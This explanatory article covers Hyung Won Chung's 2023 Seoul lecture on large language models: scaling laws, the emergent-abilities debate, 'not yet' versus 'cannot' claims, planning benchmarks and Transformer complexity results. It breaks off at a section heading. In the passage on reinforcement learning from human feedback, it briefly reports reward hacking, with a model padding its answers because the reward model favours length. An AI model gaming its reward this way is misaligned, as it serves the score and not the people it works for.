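# Hyung Won Chung's 2023 lecture "Large Language Models (in 2023)"

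## What was the lecture, and who gave it?

"Large Language Models (in 2023)" is a lecture of about 50 minutes that Hyung Won Chung gave at Seoul National University in 2023, when he was a researcher at OpenAI. A large language model, such as the one that runs OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Chung explained how researchers train these models and how he thought they should think in a field whose basic facts keep changing.

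Chung made three main claims. The first was that some abilities appear only in models above a certain scale, meaning the size of the training effort. The second was that an idea that fails with current models may work with later ones, so researchers should conclude only that it does not work yet, and should keep unlearning intuitions they formed on older models. The third was that the next limit on scaling would be the training objective, the formula that defines a good answer. He proposed that models learn this formula instead of having people write it.

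### Chung's career

Chung comes from South Korea and earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, where he describes his job as working on "whatever bottleneck stood in the way of further scaling". His engineering work included helping to build T5X, software for training models on many machines at once, and helping to train PaLM, a 2022 Google language model. He also worked on getting trained models to do what people ask. His name comes first on *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, the paper on the Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5 models. His co-authors included Jason Wei, who was later his colleague at OpenAI as well. Chung covered both kinds of work in the Seoul lecture.

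Chung moved to OpenAI in February 2023, according to IQ.wiki's *Hyung Won Chung*, a weak source because it is a wiki entry. He would therefore have given the lecture in his first year there. He later contributed to o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and to Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. He also led training of Codex mini, a small model for programming. In a 2025 talk, Chung called Deep Research the first AI agent that really worked for him.

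Chung's later career is less certain. In July 2025 *Wired* reported, citing two sources, that Wei would join Meta's new Superintelligence Lab. OODA Loop's brief on that story, *Meta reportedly scores two more high-profile OpenAI researchers*, said Chung "may also join". Tech Economy's *Meta Reportedly Snatches Two More Researchers from OpenAI* (2025) reported that both men had accepted posts. Chung's own homepage lists OpenAI as his employer, so the claim that he moved rests on press reports.

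### Occasion and publication

An older version of Chung's homepage, which the web index NetAtlas copied, lists a "Seoul National University Data Science seminar" among his recent talks, along with seminars at two other Korean universities, KAIST and Sungkyunkwan. The entry probably refers to this lecture, though it has no title or date.

The recording went up on YouTube. Chung has since said he values publishing talks this way because a speaker may address 200 people in a room, but an online video can reach more viewers without any extra work by the speaker. Without a view count, press report or published comment by another researcher, there is too little evidence to estimate the Seoul lecture's audience or influence.

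The order of topics below follows ChatTube's *Scaling and Advancements in Large Language Models (in 2023)*, a machine-generated summary of the video. It is a usable guide to what Chung covered and when, but its wording looks garbled in at least one place.

### What the lecture takes for granted

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Stanford CS25*, a 2024 lecture by Wei and Chung, Wei gave the example of the unfinished sentence "Dartmouth students like to". A model might give "drink" a probability of 0.6 and "study" 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.1 over the rest of its vocabulary. If the next word in the text is "drink", training adjusts the model to raise that 0.6 toward 1.

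The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. For "drink", the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the text had continued with "study" instead, the loss would have been −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Researchers average the loss over all the tokens in a text.

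The logarithm also turns products into sums, which is useful because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the sentence continues "drink coffee" and the model gives "coffee" a probability of 0.2. The two words together then have a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and their losses, 0.51 and 1.61, add up to −ln 0.12, or 2.12. Minimising the total loss therefore makes the observed text as probable as possible. Statisticians call this objective maximum likelihood, and Chung criticised it towards the end of the lecture.

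Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions. PaLM had 540 billion of them. *LLM Introduction* (2026), a set of course slides from the American research centre Argonne National Laboratory, sets no fixed threshold for "large" but describes parameters, training data and computing power as all enormous and still growing.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. Doing this well takes many different skills. Continuing "the capital of Azerbaijan is" requires factual knowledge, and choosing "durian" over "squirrel" at the end of a shopping list of tropical fruit requires knowledge of which words belong together. Wei also pointed out that the task can be arbitrary. In a sentence he took from Wikipedia, which says that Biden married Neilia Hunter, the next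 three tokens are a comma, "a" and "student", and hardly anyone could have guessed all three.

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. In *Intuitions on Language Models*, Wei (2024) gives training compute in shorthand as model size times the amount of data. Engineers usually multiply that product by six to estimate the number of operations. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Doubling both the model size and the amount of data quadruples the compute.

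A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the scale of training. Its simplest form is L = a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, so if the first lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.7, the next should lower it to 2.43. Wei credits the idea to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. He told the Stanford students that the trend in that paper held across seven orders of magnitude of compute.

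The reason the loss keeps falling is less clear. Wei offered two explanations and called both "hand-wavy". The first is that a small model has room to memorise only some facts, while a large one can also store the rare ones. The second is that a small model is still learning grammar and has little capacity left for getting a mathematics problem exactly right.

### The course of the lecture

ChatTube divides the video into seven equal segments of about seven minutes, so its timestamps show only roughly where each topic falls. Chung began with scale, emergent abilities (which larger models have and smaller ones lack) and the need to unlearn. In the second segment, he introduced the Transformer, the design behind most large language models.

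A Transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The tokens then influence one another through a process called self-attention. The model compares two tokens by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. For example, if one token has the vector (2, 1) and two others have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products are 2 and 1. The model converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, here about 0.73 and 0.27, and updates the first token with a mixture of the other two in those proportions. Real models use vectors with thousands of entries and transform them with learned parameters before comparing them.

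For a whole text, this work consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The largest models do not fit on a single chip, and Chung spent about 15 minutes on how to divide the multiplication among many chips. He used Einstein summation, a notation that labels each dimension of a table with a letter. If X is a table with one row per training example and W is a table of parameters, their product is written "ij, jk → ik". Each entry of the result comes from a row i of X and a column k of W. The letter j is missing on the right because the computer sums over that dimension.

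The notation helps show where the work can be split. If each machine takes some of the rows i, every machine handles different examples with the same parameters, which is data parallelism. If each machine takes some of the columns k, every machine holds only part of the parameters, which is one form of model parallelism. Neither split requires the machines to exchange anything during this multiplication, but a split along j does, because each machine then has only a partial sum. Data parallelism requires an exchange later in the training step, when the machines must combine the adjustments each has worked out from its own examples. Moving numbers between machines takes time, so a good layout keeps that traffic low.

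JAX, the Google programming library underneath T5X, saves programmers from arranging all this by hand. They can write the calculation as if for one machine and state how to split the tables, and a compiler then distributes the work and adds the necessary communication. ChatTube's outline mentions "parallelized decorators" at this point, which is probably a muddled reference to JAX. A decorator is a line of code placed above a function that changes how the function runs.

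Chung considered scaling an unsolved engineering problem. Large training runs are expensive, so a team can do only a few and has to make many choices in advance. Scaling laws are useful in practice because researchers can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and estimate how well a large run will perform before they pay for it.

About 28 minutes into the lecture, Chung turned from pre-training to the training that follows it. A pre-trained model continues text rather than answering questions, so it may not give a crisp reply, and it will often continue a harmful prompt as naturally as a harmless one. Instruction fine-tuning, the subject of Chung's Flan papers, addresses this by training the model further on tasks phrased as ordinary instructions, with answers supplied. Adding a wider variety of tasks improves the model, though the gains eventually become small.

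This method still needs someone to supply a correct answer, and many requests have no single correct answer. A request for a poem has countless good replies, but maximum likelihood trains the model towards the one in the data. From about the thirty-fifth minute, Chung presented an alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. The language model then learns by trial and error to write answers that score highly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score in a way that nobody wanted. For example, Chung said, if the scoring favours longer answers, the model learns to write longer ones. He still thought the method was worth studying, and ended by proposing that the next generation of AI systems learn their objective.

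## Do some abilities appear only in larger models?

Chung's first claim draws on a paper by his Google colleagues. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of accuracy against training compute, the line stays flat at the level of guessing, then rises. Someone who had trained only the small models and extended the flat line would have wrongly predicted that the large ones would fail too.

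### The evidence for emergent abilities

One of the paper's examples is arithmetic, specifically three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The questions come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. The models saw two worked examples before each question and had no further training. OpenAI's GPT-3 models and Google's LaMDA models both scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3 then rose clearly above that level at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations, and LaMDA at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3, so the threshold did not depend on the task alone.

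Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing. PaLM, which Chung had helped to train, beat chance only in its largest version, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

At his Stanford lecture with Chung, Wei described how performance on 202 BIG-Bench tasks changed with scale. Accuracy jumped from chance on 33% of them, rose smoothly on 29%, stayed flat on 22%, showed no correlation with scale on 13% and got worse with scale on 2%. The 33% matches the 67 BIG-Bench tasks that Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* sorts by the model in which each first appeared. For 25 of the 67, that was PaLM 540B, the largest model on the list, so some of the flat tasks may have needed an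 even larger model.

The count depends on judgement, because two coauthors classified the BIG-Bench tasks by hand for the 2022 paper, and they acknowledged that "near-random" is a partly subjective label. They found no clear pattern by subject. Analogical reasoning had one of the highest shares of emergent tasks, while arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares.

These jumps are compatible with the smooth scaling laws for loss. Wei told the Stanford students to think of the overall loss as a weighted sum of the losses on many kinds of text. A good model already handles grammar almost perfectly, so further scaling barely changes its loss on grammar, while its loss on mathematics may drop suddenly. If mathematics made up 1% of the text and its loss fell from 3 to 1, the overall loss would fall by only 0.02, too little to notice on the curve.

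### The objection about measurement

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a correct answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

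| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

When a model's per-token accuracy improves from 0.5 to 0.8, its score barely rises on a test that accepts only perfect answers. The much smaller improvement from 0.8 to 0.95 then looks like a breakthrough, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real tokens are not independent, but they found that the formula roughly reproduces the shape of the published curves.

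Researchers tested whether sudden gains in ability depend on how answers are scored. They set four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they gave credit only for exact answers, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

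They also generated more test questions. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of 100 sums, so a small test can miss a weak ability. On the larger tests, every GPT-3 model, including the smallest, did better than chance.

Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. On a question with two options, a model gets no marks if it gives the right answer a probability of 0.45, but full marks if it gives it 0.55. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, falls only from about 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score on multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

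More than 92% of the emergent abilities on Wei's list from BIG-Bench were measured by multiple-choice grading or exact matching. How much this proves depends on how many of the other tasks also use those two measures, because more jumps will appear under common measures than under rare ones.

Finally, the Stanford group deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They got a similar result when they gave a Transformer credit only for classifying every handwritten character in a sequence correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring created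 every jump in language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility of real emergent abilities.

Wei and his co-authors had anticipated part of this in their 2022 paper. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. The two groups therefore agreed that small models can improve without becoming more accurate. They disagreed about how much that matters, which depends on whether the question is if the ability is new, if the change is abrupt or if anyone could have predicted it.

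### Is the ability new?

The larger arithmetic tests count against Wei on a strict reading of the definition. If the smallest GPT-3 model gets some sums right, small models have the ability, even if it is weak.

Wei argues that this is the wrong standard. When someone at the Stanford lecture asked him about the "mirage" paper, he said that a different metric makes the curve look different but that "the language model abilities are real". In a blog post the year before, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he had pointed out that a person who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for partial credit for 37. The same holds for a program that fails because of one wrong line. For someone who needs the whole answer, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts cannot do the task, while one that succeeds 60% of the time can.

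Others think "emergence" should have a stricter meaning. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell report in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treat it as the sudden appearance of an ability. They think a network would have to form a new, simpler internal description of its subject and use it to perform the task, and that a jump or a surprise is not enough. They compare this to fluid dynamics, which lets an engineer use a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, to predict the flow of water instead of following each molecule.

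They give five conditions, at least some of which must hold:

- Adding components produces a new internal organisation.
- The system changes rapidly from one organisation to another.
- The system compresses what it has learned and uses the compressed version.
- It finds a small set of basic units from which it can build the rest.
- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

Accuracy scores alone cannot establish most of these, because they reveal little about a network's internal workings. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a Transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to form an internal map of the board. Later work suggested that the map might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for emergence in language models to be provocative but incomplete. Chung's claim is only about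 what models can do at different scales, so it does not require emergence in this stronger sense.

### Is the change abrupt?

Some of the apparent abruptness comes from gaps in size between the models. Krakauer and colleagues cite results on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The results include no model between the last two, so we can't tell how steep the rise was. Counting an answer as correct only if every digit is right also makes the rise look more abrupt. If every answer had three digits, each independently right with the same probability, those scores would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit, a much steadier climb.

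Other jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese. Models clearly improved only after their pre-training loss fell below a certain level, which was the same whether they were scored by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score. This conflicts with the Stanford group's LaMDA result, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

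Chance may explain much of the remaining abruptness. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and, usually, the random order of its training data. Training a large model is so expensive that developers rarely repeat a run with a different seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) did so with small Transformers, training 200 at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers.

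At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but the most common result switched from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher with one run per size would probably have seen a sudden jump there. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

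The experiment also showed a real minimum depth, since single-layer models failed at every width. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, but models had to be larger before most runs succeeded, so the visible jump came well after the task became learnable.

Zhao and colleagues then tested two existing language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last layer of each model in 80 different ways and continued training on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. Some of the smaller model's runs scored near 0%, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all scored around 25% or higher. A score near 0% meant that the model was not giving valid multiple-choice answers, so the split mostly reflects whether the model used the answer format and is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

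Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models, and studied ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs succeeded at each size from 160 million parameters up. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

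In one run that the researchers plotted in detail, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. At the same time, some of the model's self-attention weights went from being spread almost evenly to being concentrated on the tokens the model needed to copy. When they put the later attention patterns into the earlier version, it gained most of the improvement. For these simple tasks, the bottleneck was learning which tokens to attend to, and larger models learned this sooner and more reliably.

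By November 2026, the "mirage" explanation looked partly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but sharp transitions also occur in continuous measures and in models' internal representations.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer concluded from his results that with artificial general intelligence, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". This went further than his experiments, which mostly rescored already known abilities. A forecaster has to predict the smooth measure and then convert it into the one that matters, which magnifies small errors. In the ten-token example, predicting a per-token probability of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.95 would mean forecasting 35%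 accuracy instead of 60%.

Wei made a similar objection in his blog post. He accepted that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it predicted exact-match accuracy, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He wrote that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute, but could not predict other behaviours even from models with half the compute.

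Forecasts have improved since then. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve. The average can still be low when errors are large on the few tasks where accuracy jumps.

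Performance on many tasks also remains hard to forecast. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), realistic changes to the training data, the task or the experimental setup can change the shape of the scaling curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

Looking inside a model may give earlier warning of a new ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small Transformers with identical settings and predicted when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Induction requires an attention component that attends to the previous token, and Howe used the formation of that component as the signal. Runs that formed it earlier almost always learned induction earlier (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 means the order matches perfectly). The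 median warning came 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training.

Howe built an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for something other than induction, and the simple rule gave false alarms in all ten runs where induction could not develop. A rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method works only when researchers already know which internal change comes before the ability, and Howe claims the result only for small models.

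### What survives of Chung's claim

Chung was right on the practical point that small models fail some tasks almost every time, while larger models of the same family can do them. Results from the small models alone may give no useful hint of the change. The Stanford group's experiments are consistent with this, because a smooth rise in per-token accuracy can still make a useless model useful.

The evidence that abilities appear at a "certain scale" is weaker. Wei and colleagues themselves reported 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, even though PaLM had used less compute. They suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this. Instruction fine-tuning, one of Chung's subjects, at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but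 other researchers later made it work in a model with 11 billion.

Loss may predict a model's abilities better than size does. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with the same perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss, have the same abilities, so a small model with good training could match a larger one. The Qwen runs suggest that this match is only approximate, since their training losses formed a single smooth cluster while their MMLU results formed several. Chung's claim is therefore safest for models that share a design and a training method. Among such models, larger ones are more likely to acquire a given ability, and the smallest may have almost no chance.

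## When should a researcher say "not yet" instead of "cannot"?

If larger models can do what smaller ones almost never can, an idea that fails on one model may work on a later one. Chung argued that in most sciences, an idea that does not work today will not work in three years either, because the underlying facts stay the same. But an experiment with a language model tests an idea together with the best model of its day, which developers soon replace. When the experiment fails, a researcher should therefore conclude only that the idea does not work yet, and should note which model it failed on.

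Chung advised researchers to write up experiments that fail because the model is not capable enough, keep them easy to run again, and repeat them as soon as a better model comes out. Seeing which old failures now succeed teaches researchers what scale changes. He also thought experience could become a handicap, because people who worked for years with weaker models must keep unlearning intuitions that no longer hold, while newcomers have less to unlearn.

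In *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, Wei describes habits that researchers have had to drop. From the early 2010s to 2017, they typically took a fixed benchmark such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and tried to beat the previous method by a few points. Researchers now put much of their effort into the data, and each model does so many tasks that it is hard to call one strictly better than another.

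Conclusions about how models work can go out of date as well. Wei gives an example in *Some intuitions about large language models*. Researchers gave GPT-3 prompts containing worked examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative, and found that it did almost as well when the labels were random. They suggested that it learned the format and the possible labels from the examples, but not how reviews and labels were connected. Later researchers reversed the labels, so that "positive" meant negative. Small models kept labeling reviews the usual way, but large ones, including PaLM 540B, followed the reversed labels. Random and reversed labels are different tests, so the first experiment may have been sound, but its conclusion about GPT-3 did not hold for all language models.

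In a later talk, Chung compared this kind of progress to a flower bud. Someone who watches it for ten minutes sees no change, but it is on its way to becoming a rose. The comparison makes the problem look easier than it is, because everyone knows that buds open, while a researcher with a failed experiment does not know whether the experiment will ever work.

### Why a trend can mislead

Testing models of several sizes and extending the trend might help a researcher find out, but it can also mislead, as Wei showed at his Stanford lecture with Chung. His prompt is an instruction to repeat "All that glisters is not glib", followed by the same sentence without its last word, so the correct answer is "glib". In Wei's sketch of the results, a very small model gets this right, a somewhat larger one does worse, and a large one gets it right again.

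Wei explained the dip by splitting the task into three subtasks.

| Subtask | Very small model | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat some text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recall the original quotation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follow the instruction | No | No | Yes |
| Word the model writes | glib | gold | glib |

The very small model copies the sentence because it can do nothing else. The small model has learned the original line, "All that glisters is not gold", and changes the ending to match it. The large model has also learned the line, but it follows the instruction. No subtask gets worse with size, yet performance on the whole task falls and then recovers. Anyone who had tested only the two smaller models would have predicted that the large one would fail.

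Wei drew these curves as an illustration and named no models, but real tasks can behave the same way. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) retested 11 tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, using models trained with up to five times as much compute as in the original experiments. Performance fell and then recovered on six tasks but kept getting worse on four, so using a larger model does not fix every failure.

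A positive result can also go out of date. In this example, the very small model was right only because it had not learned the quotation, and that success disappeared once a model had learned it.

Reading a model's answers can show more than its score does. One prompt in Wei's slides asks for a Spanish translation of "I like to play soccer and tennis". Two small models, ada and babbage, repeated the English sentence, while the larger curie translated it. A score near zero would not show that the smaller models were copying.

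Wei also advised the Stanford students to plot how their results change with scale. For example, a researcher who gets a disappointing result after training a model on a set of examples can compare it with the result from half of them. Collecting more examples might help if the result from half is much worse, but probably won't if it is the same. This check takes little effort, but it can't show whether the curve turns further along, as in the "glib" case. It also won't catch a programming error or a set of wrong labels, which a stronger model may not fix.

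### Can language models plan?

Planning is a good test of Chung's rule because researchers made a clear "cannot" claim about it and kept testing new models. In 2022, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. One of their main tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. The model reads the rules, the starting arrangement and the goal, then writes a list of moves. A program checks whether the moves are legal and reach the goal.

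Suppose block A sits on block B and the goal is to have B on A. A correct plan is to unstack A from B, put A down, pick up B and stack it on A. The researchers also made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic but replaces the words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A system that works only from the stated rules should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on familiar descriptions of stacking blocks should do much worse on the disguised one.

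GPT-4 did much worse, solving about 35% of 600 ordinary problems and only one of the 600 disguised ones without a worked example. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that o1-preview, an early version of the reasoning model o1, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The claim that models could not solve ordinary Blocksworld problems had lasted about two years.

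The same paper found clear limits in o1-preview. Its score fell to 37.3% when random strings of letters replaced the disguised words, and to about 24% on ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves. It often wrote plans for problems that had no solution. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every standard problem in a fraction of a second.

Valmeekam and colleagues did not think o1 had refuted their claim about large language models, because they treated it as a different kind of system. The "LRMs" in their title are large reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. The distinction is reasonable, since new training methods mattered here as well as size. But it makes "language models can't plan" a claim about one way of building them, and many readers would have taken it as a claim about what AI products would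 be able to do.

More recent models have narrowed the gap further. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared several models with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on problems from a planning competition. OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as LAMA on the standard versions. All the language models did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, though the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found. The original criticism was therefore much weaker by 2025, but still partly true.

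### Can "not yet" be wrong?

The planning results support Chung's rule, but nobody could have been sure of them in 2022. A "cannot" claim can be proved wrong. *What can LLMs never do?*, an essay on the failures of language models, states that they cannot solve Wordle or sudoku puzzles, and one model that reliably solves them is enough to refute that claim. No later model can refute someone who says that models cannot solve them yet, because if the next model fails, that person can still predict that the one after will succeed.

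Chung could reply that "not yet" is an instruction to keep the experiment and try again, so it requires no prediction. That works when repeating a test is cheap. A $200 rerun with a 5% chance of success is worth doing if a success would be worth more than $4,000. But the researcher still has to estimate the chance of success, and saying "not yet" doesn't supply that estimate.

Rerunning many failed experiments also creates false successes. If a laboratory reruns 20 useless ideas and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who follows Chung's advice should therefore repeat a surprising success before unlearning anything because of it.

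At Stanford, Chung suggested that researchers could make better predictions by identifying the main force behind the changes in their field, understanding it well and working out where it leads. He wanted a sense of direction more than precision, and thought that even raising the accuracy of such predictions from 1% to 10% would be useful. But knowing the general direction is not enough to predict when a particular experiment will start to work.

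The problem is hardest for tasks on which every model has failed. In Wei's count, about a fifth of the BIG-Bench tasks were flat at every model size. A student asked him whether, on tasks where accuracy later jumped, the loss had given any warning while accuracy was still flat. Wei said he had not noticed any, though the data lacked many intermediate points. In his written account, he expects further scaling to bring more abilities because it has done so before. That is a reason to expect some new abilities, but a researcher can't infer from it which of the flat tasks will be among them.

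A small test can also miss a weak ability, so a complete failure is weaker evidence of what a model can do now than it seems. A model that succeeds 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all of 100 independent attempts. A 3% success rate may be enough for a task that allows many attempts and has an easy way to check the answer. A researcher should report the number of attempts along with the failure.

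### When "cannot" is a theorem

Some limits do not depend on which model a researcher tested. A Transformer that answers immediately sends its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that this restricts what such a model can compute. If the model stores its numbers with limited precision, anything it can compute in one pass can also be computed by a type of circuit whose depth does not increase with the input's length.

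Suppose a model is given five different cups in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, and has to give the final order. The obvious method is to follow the instructions one at a time, which takes more steps as the list gets longer. Complexity theorists generally believe that no circuit of this fixed-depth type can solve the problem for lists of every length. If they are right, no Transformer covered by the theorem can either, however much training data it has.

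The result changes when the model can write down intermediate steps. It can record the order of the cups after each instruction, and each token it writes gives it another pass through its layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for problems of this kind. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the input length, a Transformer can in principle solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

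Extra layers help too. A model can combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of eight takes three rounds, and a list of 1,000 takes about ten. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that Transformers whose depth grows at this slow rate can solve such problems. So the limit on fixed-depth models may have little effect on lists of ordinary length. The theorems don't establish whether training will find a solution that a model could represent.

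A claim can resemble one of these theorems but go much further. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a forum post, argues that a model that must write a list of moves with no intermediate output has "no chance" on a hard enough problem. That is close to what Merrill and Sabharwal proved. But the post also predicts that neither larger models nor written reasoning will supply enough computation for LLMs to become superhuman at important problems. The theorems do not support this forecast, which is about training, cost and the difficulty of particular problems, so it needs a date and a test.

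Other claims describe how current models are built. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* reports that Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 and o3, thinks models lack a good mechanism for updating their knowledge after a failure. He left OpenAI to work on the problem. He can say that current models cannot do this and still try to build one that can. To make his claim testable, Tworek would have to specify what counts as learning from a mistake.

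### Why today's failures still matter

A researcher choosing a project may care most about what models will do in two years, but someone who needs a plan by Friday has to use the tools available now. In September 2024, Fast Downward would have been a better choice than o1-preview for solving a Blocksworld problem. o1-preview might have returned a plan for an unsolvable problem, so the user would have had to check every plan.

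Later models may fix such faults, but that does not help people who rely on the current ones. A failure report is most useful to these people when it names the model and the kind of task, because they can then tell whether it applies to their work.

### Rewording a "cannot" claim

In 2023, a researcher could have made "language models can't plan" testable by writing, for example, "Without a worked example or an outside planning program, GPT-4 solves fewer than 1% of these 600 disguised Blocksworld problems. No AI model released by the end of 2024 will solve half of them under the same conditions for less than $1 per problem."

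The prediction about later models would have failed in September 2024, when o1-preview solved 52.8% of the problems at a cost of about 42 cents each, but the statement about GPT-4 would still be true. o1-preview's result would not have refuted the prediction if it had set a limit of 10 cents per problem or covered only models that answer without reasoning first. A test using random strings would not have refuted it either, because o1-preview's score of 37.3% would have been too low.

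## What did Chung think would limit further scaling?

Chung expected the training objective to be the next limit on scaling. Before making that argument, he explained at length a more familiar difficulty, spreading the computation over enough machines.

### Dividing the arithmetic

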